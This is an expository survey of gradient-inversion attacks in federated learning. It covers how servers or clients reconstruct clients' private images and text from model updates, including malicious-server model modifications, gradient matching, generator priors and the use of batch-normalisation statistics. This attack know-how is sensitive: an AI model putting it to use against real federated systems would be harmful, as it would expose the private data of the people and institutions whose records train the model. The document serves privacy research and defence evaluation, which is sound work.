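# Gradient leakage in federated learning: malicious participants compared with honest-but-curious servers

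## How training updates leak data, and who can exploit it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with the many people or organisations that hold them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind phones, which hold typed text and photos that are good training material but often too private or too bulky to upload. Each participating device, called a client, keeps its data. A central server sends the current model to the clients, and each client uses its own data to compute how the model should change, then sends back only that change, called the update. Hospitals also use federated learning, and AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a 2025 report by the Spanish and European data protection authorities, lists personalised recommendations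 and autonomous transport among its other uses.

Regulators like federated learning because raw data never leave the client. But each update is computed from that data, and researchers have shown since at least 2017 that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the data from it. This is usually called gradient leakage or gradient inversion. How much an attacker recovers depends a good deal on whether they only read updates or also interfere with the training.

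### Updates and secure aggregation

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the model's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Under the simpler of two common protocols, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k then computes a gradient Gₖ. For every weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss, its average error on the client's examples, grows as that weight grows. The server averages the gradients in proportion to the number of examples nₖ behind each, out of n in total, and moves the weights a small step η in the opposite direction:

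θ_new = θ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) Gₖ

Under FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes many gradient steps locally before it reports the resulting change in the weights. A client with 600 examples that uses batches of 10 and goes through its data five times takes 300 steps per round. McMahan and colleagues devised FedAvg to reduce communication, and in their experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

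They also saw a privacy advantage, since an update cannot contain more information than the data it came from and will generally contain much less. A footnote gives an exception. If a model's input is a list of the words in a text, the weights attached to a word get a non-zero gradient only when the client has typed that word, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the client has typed.

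The standard defence against leaks of this kind is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic version in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 2 and calculate modulo 100, with masks of 40 between the first and second, 15 between the first and third, and 70 between the second and third. The first sends 5 + 40 + 15 = 60, the second sends 7 − 40 + 70 = 37, and the third sends 2 − 15 − 70 = −83, which is 17 modulo 100. Each number looks random to the server, but together they add up to 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the true sum.

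When a phone drops out mid-round, its masks no longer cancel. The full protocol therefore splits the secrets behind the masks into shares held by the clients, so that enough remaining clients can together rebuild the missing masks. It also adds a second mask to every update, because otherwise a server could falsely claim that a client had dropped out, collect the shares and remove that client's masks. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) proved that one variant is private even against a server that actively cheats, provided that a public registry of keys prevents the server from inventing clients.

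These proofs guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, but they don't protect what the sum itself reveals. In the keyboard example, the server still learns that at least one client typed a given word, though not which client. The proofs also don't restrict which model the server sends out, and the sum depends on that model.

### Three attackers

The research literature distinguishes attackers by what they see and what they may alter.

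| Attacker | What it sees | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | The model in every round, and each client's update (only the sum under secure aggregation) | Nothing |
| Malicious server | The same | The weights or layers of the model it sends out, in some attacks differently for each client; some attacks also add fake clients |
| Malicious client | Its own data and the model it receives in each round | Its own update |

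A client never receives another client's update, but it can compute the combined update of everyone who took part by subtracting one round's model from the next and dividing by the step size. This gives the client less information than the server has, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* that most existing attacks require control over the central server.

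Researchers disagree about which attacker is the most worrying. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) consider the honest-but-curious server contrived, because a party that runs the server and wants the data has no reason to leave the model unmodified. One attacker they have in mind is a company that trains its own model through someone else's federated learning service. It can choose the model's architecture and weights but cannot change the software on clients' devices. In *Dealing Doubt*, a survey that sorts attacks by attacker, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) mention that operators usually guard a central server heavily, which would make a malicious client the more realistic threat.

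The boundary between the two kinds of server is also less clear than in the table. Fowl and colleagues point out that several nominally honest-but-curious attacks worked on unusually wide models or special activation functions, which a server might well choose with the attack in mind. Even a server that changes nothing may have outside knowledge about the clients' data. In *SoK*, a review of 107 publications, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) distinguish eight threat models, including passive servers with such auxiliary knowledge and active servers with a surrogate dataset.

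### The leak in a linear layer

The reason why an update gives data away is easiest to see in a linear layer, also known as a fully connected layer, one of the basic building blocks of neural networks. It computes y = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Its ith output is yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, with wᵢ the ith row of W. Write gᵢ for ∂L/∂yᵢ, the sensitivity of the loss L to that output. If the bias rises by a small amount, the output rises by the same amount. If the weight on the jth input rises, the output rises by that amount times xⱼ. The chain rule therefore gives

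∂L/∂bᵢ = gᵢ and ∂L/∂wᵢ = gᵢ x.

Under FedSGD, the client sends the gradients for a fully connected layer's biases and weights. For neuron i, these are gᵢ and gᵢx, where x is the layer's input. Whenever gᵢ is not zero, the attacker can divide the second by the first to recover x exactly. If the layer is the first in the network, x is the client's record, such as the pixels of a photograph. In a later layer, x is an intermediate representation, and the attacker still has to work backwards from it to the record. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to discuss this kind of leakage to an honest-but-curious server.

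A batch of several examples spoils the division. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so the attacker gets

(Σₜ gᵢₜ xₜ) / (Σₜ gᵢₜ),

where t runs over the examples; the batch size appears above and below the line and cancels. Take two inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), whose output gradients at some row are 2 and 1. They contribute (2,0) and (0,1) to the weight gradient, which comes to (2,1), and 2 and 1 to the bias gradient, which comes to 3. Division gives (0.67, 0.33), which is neither input. From this row alone the attacker cannot even tell that there were two inputs, because a single input (2/3, 1/3) with an output gradient of 3 would have produced the same numbers.

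Other rows of the layer mix the same inputs in other proportions. Output gradients of 1 and 3, for example, would give (0.25, 0.75). A layer with 1,000 rows can produce 1,000 mixtures of the same batch, but the client does not send the proportions.

A row sometimes isolates a single example by chance. Many networks pass a linear layer's outputs through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an example with a negative output at some row contributes nothing to that row's gradient. Had this happened to (0,1) in the case above, the weight gradient would have been (2,0) and the bias gradient 2, and the division would have returned (1,0). In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens when the server leaves ordinary random weights unchanged. From film reviews in the IMDB dataset, they extracted with zero error 90% of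 a batch of 20, 55% of a batch of 50, 25% of a batch of 100 and 13% of a batch of 200. For batches of 100 images and a layer of 1,000 rows, the share was around 20% on the ImageNet photographs and 4 to 6% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The leak persisted after training. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the share was 23% before training and 27% after 30 passes through the data.

These shares are considerable for an attack that only requires division. But they depend on having a fully connected layer at the input (for text, directly after the layer that turns words into vectors), and most modern image networks begin with convolutional layers instead.

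FedAvg's local training steps do not necessarily prevent leakage. If a client trains for several steps on a single example x, each step changes a row of the first layer's weights by some multiple c of x and the corresponding bias by c, so the ratio of the total changes is still x, as Boenisch and colleagues show. If the steps use different examples, the total change is again a mixture. Fowl and colleagues therefore regard averaging over local steps as no more secure in principle than averaging over data points. Under secure aggregation, the sum of 100 FedSGD updates from ten examples each is likewise equivalent, for an attacker, to an update from one batch of 1,000.

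The update contains the training examples blended together, and how a server can separate them depends on whether it is honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious server has to work with the update it receives. It can try gradient matching, which searches for dummy data whose gradient resembles the observed one. A malicious server can reduce the mixing beforehand, for instance by adding an imprint module, a layer that sorts the examples into different rows.

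### The claim of Shi and colleagues

A survey by Shi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that malicious attackers are much more effective than honest-but-curious ones. It found that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct single images accurately but struggles with larger batches, higher-resolution images and language. Many of these attacks also need information the server is unlikely to have, such as the statistics of the private batch. Attacks by malicious participants work on larger batches and longer text. The survey's strongest claim is that they reach "arbitrarily large batch sizes and token count" (tokens are the words or word pieces that a language model reads).

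The survey's best honest-but-curious result for batch size and resolution is the recovery of 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet pictures from a batch of 100. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) also put the limit of the attacks then known at batches of 100. The survey lists malicious attacks on ImageNet with batches of up to 256. For text, it reports that an honest-but-curious attack reached a ROUGE-L score of around 0.3 at batch sizes above 16. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and a perfect score is 1. Of the malicious text attacks the survey cites, one recovered passages of 250 tokens and another handled batches of 512 sequences.

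The direction of this evidence is clear enough, but the comparison is loose because the survey collects published results for attacks that used different models, datasets and measures of success. The largest batch in its table of malicious attacks is 512, which is far short of arbitrarily large. All of those attacks used data with the same distribution at every client, whereas real clients' data differ. The advantage also hardly extends to malicious clients, since the only purely client-side attack in the table used batches of 8 to 32 images.

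Later reviewers also disagree. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review), Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) judge the threat from gradient inversion in practical systems to be limited. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), however, lists large batches and language models among the settings that the attacks have since reached.

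### What counts as a successful attack

If both kinds of attacker have recovered data from ImageNet batches of 100, batch size alone doesn't distinguish them. A comparison also has to consider how much of the batch each one recovered and how accurately.

Researchers usually measure how closely a reconstructed image matches the original with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. A typical error of 0.1 per pixel gives 20 decibels, and 0.01 gives 40. *See through Gradients* (2021), an influential honest-but-curious attack on ImageNet, reports 12.9 decibels in its more favourable setting, a typical error of about 0.23 per pixel. Despite this large error, some of the reconstructions show recognisable content. PSNR compares images pixel by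 pixel, so a slightly shifted picture of a face can score badly and still identify the person. For this reason, Carletti and colleagues warn that image-similarity measures often understate the privacy risk.

For text, ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words between the original and the recovered text, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of adjacent word pairs, here on a scale from 0 to 100. If the original is "the patient has a severe allergy" and the attacker recovers "a severe patient has the allergy", all six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 100. Only two of the five pairs match ("patient has" and "a severe"), so ROUGE-2 is 40. A high ROUGE-1 with a low ROUGE-2 means that the attacker has recovered the words but not their order.

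Other measures count recovered examples. *See through Gradients* introduced Image Identifiability Precision, the share of reconstructions whose nearest real image, judged by a neural network's features, is the true original. Fowl and colleagues report that the paper's attack scored 28% on a batch of 48, or about 13 images, and call the measure charitable. The percentages from Boenisch and colleagues above are much stricter because they count an example only if the error is zero, so the two measures should not be ranked together.

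All of these scores require the original data, which an attacker does not have. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More Guessing* that many attacks may fail to separate the records in a gradient and return a wrong reconstruction without any indication that it is wrong. A person can judge whether a reconstructed picture or sentence is plausible, but this is much harder with a row of numbers from a medical table.

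The number of recovered examples needs the most care when comparing attacks because, as Shi and colleagues note, researchers generally call an attack successful if it recovers at least one image from the batch. Fowl and colleagues report two different kinds of result for their malicious-server attack. In one setting, they expect to recover more than 32 images perfectly from a batch of 64. In another, they calculate the chance of extracting a single image from a batch of 4,096, which would leave the other 4,095 mixed together.

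## Gradient matching: how it works and how it fails as batches and images grow

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, so a server that doesn't modify the model usually cannot recover the pixels by division. It can instead use gradient matching, the main attack on images for an honest-but-curious server. Because the server has the model's weights, it can compute the gradient that any image would produce. It starts from a made-up image and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the one the client sent.

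### The search, step by step

The attacker creates one dummy image of random noise for each example in the batch, runs these images through the same model the client used, and computes their gradient. The attacker then measures the distance between this gradient and the observed one, and usually adds an image prior, which is a penalty for pictures that don't look natural. Next, the attacker calculates how to change each pixel to reduce the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats the process with the updated images, often 20,000 times or more. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and only the data change.

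A model with a single weight w = 1 illustrates the search. It predicts wx, with a loss of ½(wx − y)² and a label y of 0, so the gradient is (wx − y)x, which equals x². If the client's private value is 2, the server receives a gradient of 4. If the server first guesses 3, the guess has a gradient of 9, and its squared distance from 4 is 25. A descent step of 0.01 times the slope of this squared distance lowers the guess to 2.4 and the squared distance to 3.1. A second step lowers the guess to 2.23, and further guesses approach 2.

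If the server had started from −3, it would have converged on −2, which also has a gradient of 4. Averaging over a batch adds more false solutions. The private values 1 and 7 have an average gradient of (1 + 49)/2 = 25, but so do 5 and 5. A real network has millions of weights, and each supplies another equation. Together, these equations rule out most false solutions, but not all.

### From single small images to batches of photographs

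Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the attack. They treated both the dummy image x′ and its label y′ as unknown and looked for the pair that minimised

‖∇L(x′, y′) − G‖²,

where G is the observed gradient and ∇L(x′, y′) the gradient of the dummy pair with respect to the model's weights. They used no image prior. On single images from four datasets, including small photographs and faces, the results were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels.

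However, the networks were unusually easy to attack. Correcting a dummy image requires differentiating a gradient, and ReLU's kink makes these second derivatives useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. They also removed strides, which make convolutional layers skip pixels, and left the weights at their random initial values.

Batches made gradient matching harder from the start. The order of the images doesn't change the average gradient, so a batch of N images has N! equally good solutions, which is 40,320 for a batch of eight. Zhu and colleagues thought this left the search without a clear direction, and got it to converge by updating one dummy image at a time. Even then, the attack worked only for batches of up to 8 and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They suggested larger batches and higher resolution as defences.

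*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) found that the search had difficulty converging and did not consistently find the right labels. The paper showed how to extract the label directly from the gradient. Most later attacks determine the labels first, then search only for the images.

In the same year, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, brought the attack to realistic networks. They replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. Gradients shrink as a network learns, so their length mainly reflects the state of training, while the direction still carries information about the image. As a prior they used total variation, TV(x′), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises noise. The attacker minimises

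1 − ⟨∇L(x′, y), G⟩ / (‖∇L(x′, y)‖ ‖G‖) + α TV(x′)

over images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where α sets the strength of the prior.

On ten CIFAR-10 images and a trained 18-layer network, this attack averaged 20.1 decibels. Going back to the squared distance lowered the score to 15.1, and going back to the 2019 optimisation algorithm lowered it to 5.1. Removing the total-variation prior lowered it only to 20.0, so the prior hardly mattered at this image size. The 2019 method still did far better on the small, smooth, untrained network it was designed for, scoring 46.3 decibels against 18.0 for this attack. On a trained ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, the 2019 method scored 6.9 and this attack 14.0.

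Geiping and colleagues also recovered single ImageNet photographs from a trained 152-layer network, though the quality depended heavily on the picture. Two photographs of a fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. Batches were much harder to recover: with five local training steps on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 25.1 decibels for a single image to 16.6 for a batch of eight. In their largest test, they averaged the gradients of 100 CIFAR-100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the object was easy to make out in the best five. Because averaging degraded some images much less than others, an attacker who needs only one or two pictures may do better than the average score suggests.

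*See through Gradients*, by Yin and colleagues at Nvidia, extended the attack to batches of ImageNet photographs in 2021 with three additions. The first extracts the labels of a whole batch, provided that no two images share a label. The second is a prior based on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal features by their mean and variance. The prior penalises dummy images whose features have the wrong mean or variance, so the attacker needs the right values. The third runs several searches from different random starting points, aligns and averages the resulting pictures, and penalises each search for straying from the average.

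Yin and colleagues measured what each part contributed on a batch of eight images. The initial random noise had a PSNR of 9.96 decibels. Gradient matching alone raised this to 10.75, though features of one picture leaked into others. A prior-based method that used the labels but not the gradient scored 10.13. Combining the gradient and priors gave 12.06, and adding the consensus among searches raised the score to 12.93. They aligned each reconstruction with its original before computing PSNR, so shifts that count as errors in other papers did not lower these scores.

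At a batch size of 48, the largest tested, Image Identifiability Precision was about 28%. Filling the batches with the images that had the largest gradients in their classes nearly doubled that figure. An unusual image, one that the network has not fitted well, may therefore leak far more than a typical one.

### Why larger batches and larger images are harder

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528. The attacker has to find all of these numbers for every image in the batch, which means 24,576 unknowns for eight small images and 7.2 million for 48 ImageNet photographs at the larger size. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the batch size and to the square of an image's side length.

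This alone does not make the problem unsolvable. ResNet-50, the network Yin and colleagues attacked, has roughly 25 million weights, so even the batch of 48 gives more equations than unknowns. But as Geiping and colleagues point out, the equations are non-linear and often ill-conditioned, so very different images can satisfy them almost equally well.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tried to prove how the error depends on size. Their theorem states that after I steps the distance between the reconstructed batch and the true one is at most

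(1 − μ/(μ+M))ᴵ D₀ + (κ/μ) √(2BCHW(μ+M)).

D₀ is the distance at the start, B is the batch size, and C, H and W are the number of colour channels, the image height and the image width. The constants μ and M describe the curvature of the objective, and κ limits how much the search direction varies between training rounds. The first term shrinks as the search goes on, leaving the second, which grows with the square root of the number of unknowns.

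The theorem explains less than it seems to. It bounds the total error over all pixels, which grows with the square root of the number of pixels even if the typical error per pixel, on which PSNR depends, stays the same. It also assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single minimum. Real objectives have many, and Yin and colleagues reconstructed a different image from each random start.

The private batch is harder to find when more batches have nearly the same gradient. Guo and colleagues also observed that the gradients of different images lie closer together in a trained network than in an untrained one, and that attacks on trained networks work less well. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Searches from different starting points ended in pictures with jumbled patches or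 heavy noise, even though their gradients almost matched the original's. The clients in these tests trained only a small set of added weights, which makes such near-matches more likely because the server gets fewer equations.

With several images in the batch, the attacker also has to work out which image each feature belongs to. *ARES* (2026) says that the contributions of different examples become entangled as the batch grows. Different sets of images can produce similar combined gradients, just as 1 and 7 have the same sum of squares as 5 and 5. This explains why Yin and colleagues saw features of one image appear in another.

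Labels help to keep the images apart, as long as they differ. If one dummy image has the label "dog" and another "ship", swapping the two pictures changes the gradient. If both are dogs, it does not. Geiping and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their batch experiments by using only images with different labels. Guo and colleagues measured its effect on batches of four CIFAR-10 images:

| Images with the same label | PSNR (decibels) | Similarity of one image's gradient to the batch's |
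|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | −0.03 |
| Two | 20.0 | 0.74 |
| Three | 18.4 | 0.90 |
| Four | 14.0 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients with the same direction. When all four images share a label, each image's gradient has nearly the same direction as the whole batch's, so separating the images does little to reduce the cosine distance. The first PSNR figure is uncertain because the study prints identical scores for single CIFAR-10 images, and one of the two may be a copying error.

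With larger images, the attack can recover the right features but put them in the wrong places. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the picture, so it responds to an object in much the same way wherever the object is. Yin and colleagues found the right features in shifted positions, and Geiping and colleagues saw a snake and a gecko appear twice. When Geiping's group built a network that treats all positions exactly alike, the attack could no longer locate the object at all. Ordinary networks reveal some information about position because they pad the edges of the picture with zeros. Pooling layers and strides also remove fine detail by merging or skipping neighbouring values.

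Interchangeable image order, blending between images and repeated labels arise only in batches of more than one image. Lost positions and lost detail also affect single images, and they matter more at high resolution, where there is more detail to lose. Larger batches and larger images both add unknowns and false solutions where the search can get stuck.

Guo and colleagues found that doubling the resolution harmed reconstruction more than doubling the batch size, but doubling both height and width quadruples the number of pixels. Their scores can be used to compare the two effects roughly, at a similar number of unknowns. Going from one CIFAR-100 image to one ImageNet image multiplies the unknowns by 49 and lowered the score by 5.6 decibels, while going to 64 CIFAR-100 images multiplies them by 64 and lowered it by 6.4. The images differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive,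 but it shows no sign that resolution is much worse than batch size for the same number of unknowns.

The effect of network depth is less clear. Guo and colleagues report that deeper networks trap the search in poor solutions, to the point that a single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the shallower ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues, testing on different images, had found that depth made very little difference.

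### Where the attack stands now

For their comparison, Guo and colleagues ran the 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues for 24,000 steps on 64 images from each dataset. They did not test a newer attack that searches directly for pixels, so their scores measure what a widely used attack achieves, not the best that this approach can do.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University presented a stronger attack in *Cracking Federated Privacy* at USENIX Security in 2026. They started from the observation that results depend on how the server sets the model's initial random weights. On single CIFAR-10 images, the 2020 attack scored 37.9 decibels under one common scheme and 22.7 under another. The schemes produced gradients with different numbers of zero entries, and reconstructions were worse when there were more zeros.

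Their attack therefore works in two stages. The first stage matches only the direction of the gradient, with extra weight on the entries that are not zero, and produces a coarse picture. The second stage keeps the direction term and adds

λ Σⱼ |g′ⱼ − gⱼ| / (1 + |gⱼ|),

where gⱼ is an entry of the observed gradient, g′ⱼ the same entry of the dummy gradient and λ the weight of this term. Dividing by 1 + |gⱼ| keeps a few large entries from dominating, so the search also fits the small ones, and these help it to fill in detail. The server in these experiments had no batch statistics and no outside images.

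The table gives average PSNR in decibels by batch size for an untrained ResNet-18. The rows for the 2026 attack use the less favourable of the two schemes for the initial weights.

| Attack and images | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 22.0 | – | – | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-100 (32 × 32) | 21.4 | – | – | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Guo and colleagues, ImageNet (224 × 224) | 15.8 | – | – | 12.3 | 12.2 |
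| Zhu, Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 47.7 | – | 13.6 | 12.7 | – |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues, CelebA-HQ faces (224 × 224) | 21.6 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 12.5 | – |

The new attack reconstructs single small images almost perfectly. It scored 47.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.004 per pixel, or one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The best older attack in the same test scored 25.5 decibels. On single ImageNet photographs, the new attack scored 20.5 decibels and the best older one scored 15.6.

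At a batch size of 16, this lead nearly disappears. On faces, the new attack averaged 13.2 decibels across four weight initialization schemes, against 13.4 for an attack from 2024. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than two older attacks. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest where clients compute updates from very little data, as phones may do, and that large systems with heavier local training are harder to attack.

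Scores near the bottom of the scale are weak evidence of how much an attack recovered. If the pixel values of an image have a standard deviation of 0.25, as they roughly do in CIFAR-10, a plain grey picture of the right average brightness scores 12 decibels. A score of 12.5 is therefore no evidence that the attack recovered anything in the picture, and the small drop between batches of 32 and 64 does not mean that the attack has become robust to batch size. A low score does not prove that the client is safe either, since some of Yin and colleagues' pictures were recognisable at 12.9 decibels. Scores fall less in the CIFAR-100 row than in the CIFAR-10 row, probably because Guo and colleagues chose 64 CIFAR-100 images with 64 different labels, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

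These results are for FedSGD. Zhu, Yang and colleagues scored 21.6 decibels for a single face with one local step and 15.0 with two. Guo and colleagues got no higher than 15.2 decibels on CIFAR-100 under FedAvg, even when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Geiping and colleagues had found that 100 local steps did not reduce the quality of the reconstruction, but their client used the same image at every step and an untrained network. FedAvg made gradient matching harder in the newer tests, but it does not guarantee protection.

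### What learned image generators add

Total variation only expresses that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures, contains much more knowledge of what images look like. It turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into a picture Gen(z), and the attacker can search over z instead of the pixels:

minimise d(∇L(Gen(z), y), G) over z,

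where d is a distance between gradients. This cuts the number of unknowns sharply and excludes noise and most other unnatural solutions. In return, the attacker needs a generator trained on pictures similar to the private ones. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, note that such pictures may not be available. Someone who wants a hospital's scans, for example, would first need a collection of similar scans.

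The resulting pictures may not even come from the gradient. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that uses BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. It produced convincing pictures of the right kind at every batch size they tried. It still did so when they replaced the client's gradient with random noise, as long as it had the correct labels. An attacker would learn that the client has a photograph of a dog, but the picture produced would show a different dog. On CIFAR-100, which looks different from ImageNet, the pictures did not even show things similar to those in the client's images. Yin and colleagues had seen a related weakness in 2021, when a search through BigGAN's latent vectors scored 10.15 decibels on a batch of eight, barely above random noise.

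Other attacks adjust the generator's weights, which lets it produce pictures it could not make before. Guo and colleagues tested one that recovered the actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid activations, which few current networks use. They found that the inputs to these activations mostly lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line and so mixes up the data less.

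Zhu, Yang and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested FedLeak, a generator-based attack from 2025. In their usual setup, FedLeak reached only 14.0 decibels on single CIFAR-10 images. With its own released code, it did much better and beat their attack on batches of 16. That code replaces ReLU with the sigmoid and computes gradients in training mode, in which batch-normalisation layers behave differently. The researchers think these two settings plausibly account for part of the gap.

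A third approach trains a network to turn gradients directly into images. It needs an auxiliary dataset that resembles the clients' data, and its results still got worse with larger batches and higher resolution in tests by Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues consider all three kinds of generator attack a minimal threat in practice, but their judgement of the approach that adjusts the generator rests largely on a single attack.

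Badiya and colleagues obtained better results by combining a generator with a change to the model. The server adds trainable position values to every layer of a vision transformer, and the gradients of these values reveal where each patch belongs. For single CIFAR-10 images, this raised PSNR by 10.1 decibels over the same generator attack without the added values. They describe the server as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture openly and then follows the protocol, but the extra leakage comes from a design the server chose. The attack also still needs a generator trained on similar images.

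Bouros and Liavas narrow the search without outside images. They either restrict the dummy images to combinations of the mixed inputs in a fully connected layer's gradient or steer them towards such combinations.

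## Assumptions behind the image results: batch statistics and known labels

In some of these image experiments, the attacker had more than the gradient. In 2021, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues at Princeton and Adobe noticed that the published code for Geiping and colleagues' attack also received the correct labels and the mean and variance of the private batch at every batch-normalisation layer. Clients do not need to send either. Huang and colleagues tested the attack without this extra information in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether a server can reconstruct images from clients that train normally.

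### What batch statistics add

A convolutional network turns an image into many grids of numbers called channels, each of which responds to some feature, such as an edge. Batch normalisation rescales every channel to a steady mean and spread, which makes deep networks easier to train. For a value x in a channel, the layer computes

x̂ = γ (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β,

where m and v are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are weights that training adjusts, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the layer calculates m and v from the current batch. In inference mode, which is intended for the finished model, it uses running averages from earlier batches instead.

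Suppose a batch has two images, with the values 2 and 6 in some channel. Their mean m and variance v are both 4, so with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, the batch normalization layer outputs −1 and 1. It gives the same outputs for the values 10 and 14, or 0 and 100. The later layers therefore have identical gradients in all three cases, and an attacker cannot tell from them which batch the client had. An attacker who also knows m and v can undo the normalization and recover the original values, 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6.

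The attacker also needs the batch statistics to repeat the client's computation. If the server used running averages with a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, the true values would be normalized to −1 and 0.33. Even the right images would then produce the wrong gradient, and the search would move away from them.

The server does not need to know any of this for training, because it only has to average the gradients. In the setting that Huang and colleagues consider realistic, clients keep their running averages to themselves and release a combined version when training ends. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that if clients never share these averages, they end up with personalised models instead of one common model. Withholding the statistics does not protect a network that is shallow enough to do without batch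 normalisation, or one that replaces it with a method that uses fixed constants.

Clients that do share their running averages give away more than they might expect, as Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, show. By default, one training step replaces the old average r_old with r_new = 0.9 r_old + 0.1 m. The server sent out r_old itself, so it can calculate

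m = 10 r_new − 9 r_old.

If each new batch has a weight of one-tenth in the running average, and the average fell from 5 to 4.9, the batch mean was (4.9 − 0.9 × 5) / 0.1 = 4. The server can calculate the batch variance in the same way, with a small correction for the number of values. Earlier attacks used the updated average, r_new, as their target, although nine-tenths of it came from the server. The calculation is exact only if the client takes a single local step and the server knows the weight given to each new batch.

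### The attack without the statistics

Huang and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images and on single ImageNet photographs. They compared an attacker who knew the exact statistics with two who did not. One simply used the running averages over all the training data in their place. The other normalised the dummy images with their own mean and variance, and added a penalty to keep these near the running averages μ and σ²:

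Σₗ ‖mean(xₗ) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖var(xₗ) − σ²ₗ‖,

where xₗ stands for the dummy images' features at layer l.

| Statistics used by the attacker | 16 CIFAR-10 images | One ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values for the private batch | Best reconstruction | Best reconstruction |
| Running averages | Poor quality | Poor quality |
| Inferred during the attack | Much better than with running averages, but some details missing | Unrecognisable |

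The ImageNet failure is unlikely to be bad luck, because Huang and colleagues repeated the attack five times and showed the best reconstruction. They did not test the attack in *See through Gradients*, because its code was not available.

For CIFAR-10, they also measured LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features that a trained network detects in two images. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a worse reconstruction. The table gives their results for 50 images on ResNet-18 without any defence. The attacker knew the labels throughout.

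| Batch size | Statistics | Average LPIPS | Best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 16 | Known | 0.41 or 0.45 | 0.21 or 0.18 |
| 16 | Unknown | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 32 | Known | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | Unknown | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The paper gives two different results for batches of 16 with known statistics. Whichever is used, removing the statistics raised the average score by less than 0.1, no more than the typical spread between images. Going from one image to 16 raised it by more than 0.2. Huang and colleagues write that relaxing the assumptions substantially weakens the attack. Their ImageNet photograph supports this well, but the CIFAR-10 averages show a modest effect. The score of the best-recovered image worsened more, from about 0.2 to 0.3.

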